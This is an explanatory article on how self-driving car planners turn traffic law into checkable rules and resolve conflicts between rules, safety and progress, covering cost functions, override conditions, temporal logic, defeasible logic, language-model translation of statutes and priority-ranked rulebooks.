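# Traffic law and ethical priorities as override rules in self-driving car controllers

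## When does a self-driving car have to choose between a rule and safety?

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had covered well over 100 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The software must obey traffic law, avoid hitting anyone and get its passengers where they are going. Usually it can do all three, but sometimes no available manoeuvre meets every requirement, and the software has to put one ahead of another.

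A human driver can resolve a conflict between a traffic rule and safety on the spot, but engineers have to code a self-driving car's response in advance. They can do this with an override rule, which states when a higher-ranked requirement sets aside a lower-ranked one, such as a traffic law. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay from The Atlantic, argues that people may forgive a driver who chooses badly in a split second, but that programmers have time to get it right and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome.

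### From sensor readings to movement

The software repeats four steps while the car moves. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene, such as a truck ahead, a cyclist beside it and a solid line on the left. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning, done by software called the planner, sets the car's path and speed. Control converts the plan into commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

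A planner works by comparing trajectories. A trajectory is one candidate plan, meaning the car's positions and speeds over the planning period, which is generally about ten seconds according to D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. To compare trajectories the planner needs a cost, a number that is lower for better plans. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple one:

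J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the gap between the car's path and the desired path at point i, and δ is the steering angle. The engineer chooses the weights C₁ and C₂. A large C₂ keeps the steering gentle but lets the car drift somewhat from the desired path, while a small C₂ keeps the car close to that path but may make the steering jerky.

Many planners use such a cost function within model predictive control (MPC). *LA-RL* (2025), a paper on highway driving, describes the standard form. The planner looks for the sequence of control inputs with the lowest total cost, subject to conditions that every step must meet, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. The car carries out only the first step, and then the planner starts again from the new position. Crossing a line therefore involves a series of small decisions, and the planner can revise the plan at each step as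 the view ahead improves.

A traffic rule can enter this chain at several points. Perception supplies the facts a rule depends on, which are not always clear. Going round a double-parked truck may be acceptable when going round a queue at a red light is not, so a US patent application, *Autonomous Vehicle Movement Around Stationary Vehicles*, has the car first judge whether the vehicle ahead is double-parked, partly from its hazard lights and whether nearby traffic is moving. In prediction, a rule can serve as an assumption about how other people will behave. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that some methods guarantee a safe fallback only if surrounding traffic behaves as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If it does not, the fallback manoeuvre might itself cause a collision.

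A rule can change what the car does most directly during planning, when the software still has alternatives to choose from. Software can also apply a rule just after planning, as a check. In Waymo's cars, a learned model generates the trajectories, and a separate layer of onboard software then verifies them. Waymo does not say whether that layer tests for compliance with traffic law as well as for danger. The control stage comes too late for such a choice because it only carries out an existing plan.

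### A blocked lane beside a solid line

Suppose a delivery truck has double-parked in the car's lane on a two-lane road. The centre line is solid and the oncoming lane is empty. The car can stop behind the truck, or it can cross the line and go round. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a very similar scene. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, a Stanford thesis, reports experiments with a real automated car on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, which marks a no-passing zone in the United States. Whether the car stops or crosses depends on how its engineers wrote the rule about the line.

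Engineers might make the rule against crossing the line a hard constraint, a condition that every accepted trajectory must meet. The planner then discards every trajectory that crosses the line, even if the other lane is empty, and the remaining trajectories all end behind the truck. In the simulation, the car braked to a stop and could not continue. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the car and the obstacle then form one larger obstacle for everyone behind them. The advantage of a hard constraint is that the engineers know the planner will never choose a trajectory that crosses the line.

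Hard constraints can also leave the planning problem with no solution. If a pedestrian steps out so close that the car can avoid them only by swerving over the line, no trajectory satisfies both "do not hit anyone" and "do not cross the line". A common remedy is to soften the constraint, so that it holds whenever some trajectory can satisfy every constraint and becomes a very large penalty when none can. This would give the planner a trajectory in the pedestrian's case, but it would not get the car out from behind the truck, because stopping there breaks no constraint.

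A weighted penalty is an amount added to a trajectory's score for breaking a rule, and other penalties can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second at a standstill adds 1 and crossing the line adds 6. Over a ten-second plan, waiting totals 10 and passing totals 6 plus a little for the extra steering, so the car goes round. If the engineers raise the line penalty to 20, the car waits. It will keep waiting unless they make the delay penalty grow with the time already lost, because each new plan looks only ten seconds ahead and produces the same totals.

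Gerdes and Thornton adjust the weight against entering the oncoming lane to suit the road. Where passing is legal, they set it low but keep a hard constraint against hitting other vehicles, so the car pulls out only when nothing is coming. Where a bend or crest could hide oncoming traffic, they would keep the weight high even if lowering it would improve mobility, and have the car use the shoulder if that is safe.

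With an override rule, the car may cross only under stated conditions. British traffic law already has such a rule for this situation. *Road markings*, the government's guidance, tells drivers not to cross a double white line when the nearer line is solid, but makes an exception for avoiding a stationary vehicle that blocks the lane. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, which *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces, adds that crossing must be necessary and the road must be clear. An engineer could copy these conditions almost directly. The line stays a hard constraint until the car detects a stationary vehicle across its lane, finds no way past within the lane, and sees that the oncoming side is clear for the whole manoeuvre. The time saved by crossing does not affect the decision.

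The design depends on a good list of conditions and accurate perception. The British exception for overtaking cyclists covers those moving at 10 mph or less, so the car has to estimate the cyclist's speed and stay behind one riding at 12 mph. Some laws are harder to encode because the programmer has to settle ambiguities that a human driver may never have to resolve. A column in the Bainbridge Review, a local newspaper in Washington State, notes that one law there lets drivers cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, but that no-passing zones are not part of that law's context. A strictly literal reading might rule out the exception in such a zone, though that would probably go against the legislators' intent.

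None of these three designs necessarily measures danger itself. Danger can be measured as expected harm, which is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of probability multiplied by severity of injury. Suppose, again with invented figures, that passing the truck carries a one-in-a-million chance of a head-on crash with severity 100, while waiting carries a one-in-100,000 chance that somebody runs into the back of the car, with severity 5. Passing then scores 0.0001 and waiting 0.00005, so the car should wait. On a straight road with a long view, the chance of a head-on crash might be ten times smaller, in which case the car should pass. The sum doesn't include the painted line, although the line may well mark a place where passing is dangerous. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* describes a case where obeying the law looks like the worse choice. A car comes to an abrupt stop for a small branch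 beside a double yellow line, with no oncoming traffic, and the human drivers behind it crash.

Sometimes the car cannot properly continue, whatever the rules permit. It then seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop. The CCAM taxonomy's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, lists mechanical breakdown and failure of the driving system among the reasons. The right kind of stop depends on the place. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body, gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault pulling onto the hard shoulder of a highway, while a slow urban shuttle with damaged forward lidar might simply halt. A car waiting behind the truck is still on its trip and will move off when the lane clears, so it is not in a minimal risk condition.

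### Three conflicts that need different answers

Keep the same road and take away the truck. A pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, and the oncoming lane is empty. A traffic rule now stands in the way of avoiding an imminent collision. D'Amato and colleagues use this case to explain their own override rule, which sets the traffic code aside when four conditions hold:

- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision.
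- No lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision.
- The software predicts greater harm from obeying.
- The manoeuvre breaches no duty of care to another road user, that is, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure them.

The car therefore swerves over the double yellow line and comes back, and the law often excuses a driver who does the same. Because the planner looks only a short way ahead, D'Amato and colleagues add a requirement. Before the car crosses the line, the planner must predict that the trajectory will end in lawful driving, a safe state or a minimal risk condition. Otherwise, a plan could look sound for ten seconds and then leave the car stranded on the wrong side of the road. Returning to the correct side matters in less urgent manoeuvres too. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in April 2024 a Waymo taxi in San Francisco crossed a double yellow line to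 pass a group of cyclists and drove at least a block on the left side of the road. Waymo said that the car had stayed in that lane too long.

If there is a car in the oncoming lane, swerving might spare the pedestrian but would endanger the people in that car. The conflict is then between one person's safety and another's, and the choice would be just as hard on a road with no markings. Popular discussion likens this situation to the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. D'Amato and colleagues have the car stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because they do not let it breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another. A planner that minimised expected harm might swerve, depending on the harm it estimated for each crash.

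Both emergencies are rare. D'Amato and colleagues expect such conflicts to be "extremely rare events" once engineers have worked carefully. Gerdes and Thornton judge a dilemma in which someone must die to be much less common than a milder one, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting another vehicle. These are experienced engineers' judgements, and neither work supports them with counts per mile driven.

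A self-driving car that has stopped behind a double-parked truck is safe, but it can't get past without crossing the solid line. Such conflicts between a rule and progress are routine, especially in cities. Gerdes and Thornton observe that human drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle, roll through stop signs and drive slightly over the limit, so often that traffic law can hardly count as an absolute limit on how people drive. *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, in which the car-parts supplier Aptiv describes its own method for ranking rules, also says that conflicts arise "frequently" in urban driving. Aptiv has a product to promote, and its examples include stopping at a green light for a jaywalker as well as passing a double-parked truck, so its "frequently" covers both emergencies and nuisances. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly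 Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco rider describes once sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. The same rider now finds that Waymo's cars manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

Preventing a crash cannot justify crossing the line in a case like that, and the engineers who have studied the question longest have given different answers over time. In 2016 J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, and Thornton suggested treating collision avoidance as a hard constraint and traffic rules as weighted costs, so that a self-driving car would fit in with human traffic. Gerdes later took a stricter view, and maintains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that such a car should break the law only to avoid a collision and that human speeding does not justify its speeding. The 2022 principles, which Gerdes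 co-wrote, require the car to follow every explicit traffic rule unless a collision is imminent. They allow flexibility only where the wording of the law does. If a statute allows crossing the line to avoid an "obstruction", for example, the software may treat a double-parked vehicle as one and go round it when that is reasonably safe. D'Amato and colleagues accept that this strictness may reduce mobility. In their view, a developer who thinks a rule holds up traffic without making anyone safer should take the matter to the regulator rather than let the car choose which laws to follow.

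## How is a traffic law turned into something a computer can check?

Legislators write traffic law for people, who can usually work out what a sentence means on a particular road. A planner needs a version that determines whether any given trajectory breaks the rule and, if so, how badly. Engineers call producing this version formalisation. Even the seemingly simple duty to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead forces them to make choices that the statute leaves open.

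### From a statute to a formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) generally requires drivers to stay far enough back that they can stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly, but it gives no distance in metres. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turns this duty and other motorway rules into formulas in four steps.

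They began by collecting the legal sources, which included the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty that many countries use as the basis of their traffic codes), court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restated each rule in more exact but still ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it before any logic appeared. Under the restated distance rule, the car must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and takes that distance away, the car has a fixed time to recover it. The third step was to define terms such as "in the same lane" and "in front of" as tests that software can run on positions and speeds. Finally, they joined the tests into a formula, which in simplified form is:

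always (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in ⇒ gap > d)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". A cut-in counts as recent for three seconds. The safe distance d comes from a separate equation:

d = v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, b its hardest braking and t its reaction time, while v_f and b_f are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle in front. The equation subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle in front from the car's own, then adds the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

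Maierhofer and colleagues set b at 10 m/s², b_f at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the required gap is just under 7 metres. A reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, would triple it to about 21 metres. The statute contains none of these numbers, so two engineers encoding the same sentence could produce cars that follow at very different distances.

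### Measuring the margin

Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their formulas as true or false. That is enough to detect a violation, but a planner may have to choose between two trajectories that both break a rule, which requires measuring how badly each one breaks it. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides this measure. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "gap minus d is at least zero". The left-hand side is the margin, which engineers call the statement's robustness. It is positive when the trajectory meets the condition and negative when it doesn't.

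STL combines these statements with words about time. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the standard definitions:

- "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment in an interval, so its robustness is the smallest margin in that interval.
- "Eventually" requires the condition to hold at one moment or more, so its robustness is the largest margin.
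- "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. For each possible moment, the software takes the second condition's margin at that moment or the first condition's lowest margin before it, whichever is smaller. The robustness is the largest of the resulting values.

Suppose the car is travelling at 22 m/s, 15 metres behind a vehicle that holds a steady 20 m/s, and nobody has cut in. The planner has two trajectories for the next three seconds. In trajectory A the car slows by 1 m/s each second until it matches the vehicle ahead. In trajectory B it keeps its speed. The equation above, with the same braking and reaction figures, gives these values in metres:

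| Time | Gap in A | Required in A | Margin in A | Gap in B | Required in B | Margin in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.00 | 11.75 | 3.25 | 15.00 | 11.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 s | 13.50 | 9.30 | 4.20 | 13.00 | 11.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 s | 13.00 | 6.95 | 6.05 | 11.00 | 11.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 s | 13.00 | 6.95 | 6.05 | 9.00 | 11.75 | −2.75 |

Because the rule uses "always", its robustness is the lowest margin in each column, or 3.25 for A and −2.75 for B. An engineer can convert robustness into a violation score by setting positive values to zero and dropping the minus sign from negative ones. Trajectory A then scores 0 and trajectory B scores 2.75. If the rule had used "eventually", B would have passed with a robustness of 3.25, because the gap was large enough at the start.

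"Eventually" suits other requirements, such as returning to the lane after passing an obstacle. Halder and colleagues use it in a scene with a broken-down vehicle, where a trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane ranks above a similar one that does not return. "Until" suits a rule such as staying behind the stop line until the light turns green. If the car creeps from 4 metres to 1 metre behind the line before the light turns green, the robustness is 1 metre.

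The standard measure depends only on the worst moment, so it gives the same score to a car that is 2.75 metres too close for an instant and one that stays that close for ten seconds. Researchers have proposed measures that average or add up the margins over time, and Halder and colleagues introduce one that combines the size of a violation with its timing. Scores for different rules may also be in different units, and being 2.75 metres too close is not obviously as bad as driving 2.75 m/s too fast. This matters when a planner has to rank conflicting rules.

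### German motorways and intersections

Earlier researchers had formalised parts of traffic law, mostly single rules or sections of the Vienna Convention. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, encoded German rules for dual carriageways at about the same time as Maierhofer and colleagues, and found no comprehensive set of formalised rules in the literature. Esterle and colleagues used linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic, which can express durations, so they could include the three seconds for recovering from a cut-in. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, still call Maierhofer and colleagues' four-step method a "touchstone".

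The motorway set has nine rules. Four general rules require drivers to keep a safe distance, avoid braking abruptly without reason, stay within the speed limits, and avoid holding up traffic. The other five prohibit stopping, prohibit U-turns and reversing, restrict passing on the right, require drivers to form an emergency lane in congestion, and require them to leave the right-hand lane free for vehicles about to join from a ramp.

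Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight of these rules against drone recordings, each lasting several seconds, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. They found that 62.92% of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, 77.92% kept to the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed all eight rules. The safe-distance formula assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A more realistic reaction time for human drivers would require larger gaps, so fewer vehicles would have passed.

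A car that followed the formalised rules exactly would therefore drive differently from most of the people around it. Maierhofer and colleagues do not think it would necessarily slow traffic, because a computer reacts faster and can safely keep a shorter gap. Their results are weaker evidence that every formula catches the violations it should. All the vehicles complied with the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but only because those situations never arose in the recordings. The recordings had no entry ramps either, so the researchers tested the ninth rule on a separate scenario.

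Intersections are harder because a driver's duties there depend on what other drivers are doing. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, encoded five rules for stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to vehicles from the right, priority signs and left turns. To work out who goes first, they gave each sign a number for each direction of travel. A vehicle going straight ahead on a priority road usually gets 5, one with no sign gets 3, one at a give-way sign gets 2 and one at a stop sign gets 1. The vehicle with the higher number has priority, and if the numbers are equal, the rule on giving way to the right applies.

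The data covered more than 2,000 road users, from recordings of two real intersections and from simulated traffic. About 90% of the recorded vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, which requires a three-second standstill just before the line. That figure overstates compliance at stop signs, because most of the vehicles never passed one and the formula counts those vehicles as compliant. Many of the violations were slow rolls through the sign, and some drivers stopped on the line or just after it. In the simulations, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The simulated vehicles behaved randomly, so this result helps test the formula but isn't evidence about real drivers.

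The intersection rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police signals, and they assume the car has a clear view. Such gaps are common. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) survey the literature in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and describe encoding a whole traffic code as arduous, so researchers tend to begin with motorways or basic intersections. Manas (2023) points out that the work needs people who understand both traffic and logic.

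### Exceptions and rules that outrank other rules

Traffic codes contain their own override rules. Many US codes forbid stopping in an intersection but allow it when necessary to avoid a conflict with other traffic. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites a 2017 study in which the AI-and-law researcher Henry Prakken examined Dutch traffic law, which also ranks its sources of instruction. A police officer's directions outrank signs and rules, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, and traffic lights outrank signs about who gives way. An officer can therefore order a car to stop on a junction even though another article forbids blocking it.

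Defeasible deontic logic can represent these patterns. "Deontic" refers to duties and permissions, and "defeasible" means that one rule's conclusion can give way to another's. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, which records which rules beat which. The conclusion of a strict rule always follows from its conditions. A defeasible rule loses to any conflicting rule that applies and ranks above it. One project in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) encodes traffic rules this way, with [O] for an obligation, [F] for a prohibition and [P] for a permission. In that notation, the rules on stopping in an intersection might read:

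- r1: in intersection ⇒ [F] stop
- r2: in intersection, conflict ahead ⇒ [P] stop
- r3: officer orders stop ⇒ [O] stop
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r1

If the only fact is that the car is in an intersection, r1 applies and the car must not stop. If a cyclist then rides across its path, r2 also applies and outranks r1, so the car may stop. If an officer orders it to stop, r3 applies and the car must stop. A new fact can reverse an earlier conclusion, which can't happen in classical logic. If two rules conflict and neither outranks the other, neither conclusion follows, so an engineer who forgets to rank them may leave the car without an answer.

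Bhuiyan used this logic to model the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, according to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. The logic determines which duty applies but, unlike STL, doesn't measure how far a trajectory falls short of that duty. One way to use both is to convert the rankings into explicit exceptions. Prakken illustrates this with the Dutch duty to keep right, which lapses in a motorway traffic jam. An officer's directions override both the duty and the exception. After conversion, the rule requires the car to keep right unless it is in a motorway jam or an officer directs otherwise. An engineer can put this condition directly into a temporal formula, much as Maierhofer and colleagues did with the cut-in.

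Prakken recommends also keeping the original ranked version, because it matches the structure of the law, and having software generate the converted version from it. Engineers could then update the rules more easily when the law changes. However, Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often intractable to write explicit exceptions in advance for every combination of conflicting requirements, so planners typically resolve such conflicts as they arise, by ranking or weighting the rules.

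### Terms the law leaves open

Software can use logic to apply a written exception, but logic can't determine what a vague word means. Prakken finds that most Dutch traffic rules are concrete, because drivers have to coordinate quickly, but that some contain vague terms. A driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping is not "reasonably possible". A more general article forbids anyone to cause danger or impede traffic, and it overrides the specific rules whenever following them would do either. Software that reasons from rules can't recognise a new kind of danger as an exception unless someone has described it in specific terms.

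Lawyers often settle the meaning of such terms by comparing a new case with old ones, and researchers have built software that does something similar. Prakken doubts that this software would help a moving car. Much of it produces arguments for two opposing sides, whereas a car needs one reliable decision. Dutch court decisions on accident liability are also too few and too inconsistent to train a dependable model.

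Prakken's solution is for the engineer to choose a policy that keeps the car within the legal meaning of a term, without having to capture that meaning in full. A numerical threshold is the simplest policy of this kind. For yellow lights, Maierhofer and colleagues require the car to stop if it can do so before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s². In the motorway rules, they treat braking as abrupt beyond 2 m/s² and define congestion as three or more vehicles ahead in the lane at no more than about 10 km/h. They argue that the law is vague partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, and that precise rules make sense for an automated car because it records the scene around it.

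Setting a cautious numerical limit does not guarantee that the car obeys the law. Prakken describes a Google car that California police stopped for driving too slowly. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety on roads with a 35 mph limit, and the car was driving at 24 mph with a queue behind it. California forbids driving slowly enough to block normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety.

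Industry standards would save each developer from guessing alone. Prakken suggests that government and industry could write them together, perhaps drawing on the guidelines insurers use to settle liability between themselves. A standard still has to refer to the law it is based on so that people know when to revise it.

Court decisions can also make a rule more exact, but they don't always. Zin and colleagues collected twenty rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. One forbids stopping on the carriageway with less than 3 metres between the vehicle and the line, which software can measure. Another lets a properly stowed load overhang the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A third allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", so an engineer programming a car to deal with a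 double-parked truck would still have to decide whether the truck was an exceptional case.

### Translation by language model

Formalising a rule by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models to do it. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes an early system called TR2MTL, which translates rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. With GPT-4 and a prompt that made the model reason step by step, it reached 72.91% accuracy.

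Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate their twenty solid-line rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and compared three methods:

| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the original wording, guided by examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Translate a version in simplified, structured English, guided by examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Identify who must do what, describe the road scene, then write the code | 15 of 20 | 25% |

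A lead of three rules in twenty is weak evidence that the last method is better. The mistakes are more informative. With one of the weaker methods, the model replaced "or" with "and" when describing a lane for traffic going straight ahead or left. With all three methods, it missed the link between a narrow lane and the ban on overtaking in it. The model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in equivalent of "until". It also failed to rank conflicting rules consistently, and it translated "safe distance" into a condition of that name with no number. Newer models might well avoid the errors of logic, but they couldn't get a number for "safe distance" from the law, because the law doesn't give one.

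Other researchers use language models to find the law that applies to a scene. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, label each one with the road features it covers, from a list of 227. With no special training, the model found nearly all the correct labels, but about four in five of the labels it chose were wrong. For example, it tended to link any mention of traffic lights to intersections and crosswalks. After they trained a short set of numerical prompts for each feature, the share of wrong labels fell to about 24%, and the model still found 95% of the correct ones.

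These errors matter because the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every feature on its label. If a traffic-light rule also had a mistaken "crosswalk" label, the system would miss it wherever there were lights but no crosswalk. In a second test, the system turned the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. These lists were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely their wording matched lists written by people. The system scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, while the best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39. The score is based on shared words, so it doesn't measure how many of the requirements were legally correct.

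Jian and colleagues also used their system as an onboard monitor during a Chinese competition for automated cars, where experts confirmed the violations it reported. Of the 20 driving systems in the competition, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. The organisers had designed the 15 test scenes to provoke violations, so these figures do not measure how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic. The results show that a monitor can detect violations as a car drives if it has accurate information about the scene. In the competition, the monitor received the exact positions of other traffic because that traffic was simulated. On an ordinary road the information comes from perception, and Manas and colleagues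 warn that small changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The software would then not apply the stop-sign rule, even if the rule itself was written correctly.

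## How does a planner decide which rule gives way?

When two rules conflict, the planner needs an order of priority as well as violation scores to determine which one should give way. Engineers can write this order down as a rulebook. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving-car company that Aptiv owned.

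### Scores, priorities and comparisons

A rulebook consists of a finite set of rules and a priority relation between them. Each rule is a function that takes an outcome and returns a violation score. The outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, because whether the car hits a pedestrian depends on how both of them move.

The priority relation is a preorder. This means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Two rules can stand in three relations, which Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, illustrates:

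- One rule outranks the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly.
- The rules rank equally, as staying on the drivable surface and respecting the lane's direction might.
- The rulebook leaves them unranked, as it might with the safety of property and the safety of animals.

The software uses these priorities to compare trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if every loss on one rule comes with a gain on a higher one. In symbols, where r(x) is the violation score of x under rule r:

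for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is some r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

If x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x, then x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not rank them.

A rulebook gives every outcome a score, however bad it is, whereas hard constraints can leave a planner with no acceptable trajectory. Censi and colleagues argue that a car facing only catastrophic options still has to pick the least catastrophic one, so the scores have to reflect the size of a violation. For a 45 km/h speed limit, they suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. These two measures can rank the same violations differently. Four seconds at 50 km/h is worse than two seconds at 60 km/h on the first measure (4 against 2) but better on the second (20 against 30). For collisions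 with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can.

When every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, the comparison is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. At the first rule where they differ, it prefers the trajectory that does better. That gain outweighs any loss on lower rules, and the other trajectory has no gain on a higher rule to offset its own loss.

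### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues work through an example much like the double-parked truck, in which a car meets an obstacle in its lane and can take one of four trajectories. For simplicity, three of the rules give each trajectory a score of 0 or 1, and the fourth uses the length of the path as the score.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
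| a: stay in lane, blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: cross the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: cross it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither ranks above the other. Trajectory a loses to all the others because it alone is blocked. Trajectory c beats d on length, the only rule on which they differ. Trajectories b and c can't be ranked against each other, because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on blockage, the only rule above those two.

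An engineer can settle this by ranking the two middle rules. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. Censi and colleagues tested both rankings on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, and the planner produced those two manoeuvres.

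Neither order makes the car wait. If a truck leaves no room to pass within the lane, b is no longer available and the planner chooses c under both orders, because blockage outranks everything else. An engineer who wanted the car to stay behind a solid line would have to rank lane keeping above blockage.

### Filling in a partial order

Censi and colleagues see the unranked pairs as useful. An authority can fix the priorities it cares about and leave manufacturers free to choose the rest. They allow three operations for adding detail:

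- Priority refinement adds a ranking between two rules, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
- Rule aggregation merges equally ranked rules into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

They prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference between two trajectories. A country could therefore add local rules at the bottom of an international rulebook without reversing any strict preference set by the international rules. A rule inserted higher up could overturn comparisons that the rules below it had settled.

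Weights still matter when a planner adds together the scores for rules of the same rank. In one experiment, a stationary vehicle delays a lane change that the car must make before turning at an intersection. The planner adds two scores, one for changing lanes too close to the intersection and one for turning away from the lane's direction. Raising the second score's weight above zero changes the path the planner selects, even though the priorities stay the same.

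A planner can always work from a complete ranking. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, notes that every rulebook can be refined into a total order without contradicting any of its preferences, and that any trajectory that is best under the refined version is also best under the original. The original may have several best trajectories, though, so two manufacturers could follow the same official rulebook and build cars that pass the same obstacle differently.

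### A collision the car cannot avoid

The ordering matters most when every option is bad. Censi and colleagues tested such a case by making their planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1.0 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s, and they limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². Its stopping distance was:

9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres

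That is already more than the gap. Stopping would also take about 2.7 seconds, in which the other vehicles would advance 2.7 metres, so the car needed roughly 15.6 metres. If it braked fully in its own lane, it would hit the vehicle there after about 1.5 seconds while still moving at about 4.1 m/s (15 km/h).

In one scenario, a vehicle was driving against the direction of traffic in the car's lane. The violation score for a collision was the car's expected speed at impact. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two, ranking the rule against collisions that would be the car's own fault above the rule against collisions caused by someone else. Swerving into the opposite lane would put the car at fault, while hitting the wrong-way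 vehicle would be the other party's fault.

Suppose the swerve would have cut the impact speed to 3 m/s, an invented figure. Staying in lane scores 0 for at-fault collisions and 4.1 for other collisions, while swerving scores 3 and 0. The planner compares the at-fault scores first and stays in lane because 0 is lower than 3. It doesn't use the impact speed in the lane to decide, so the car would stay there even if the swerve reduced the impact to walking pace.

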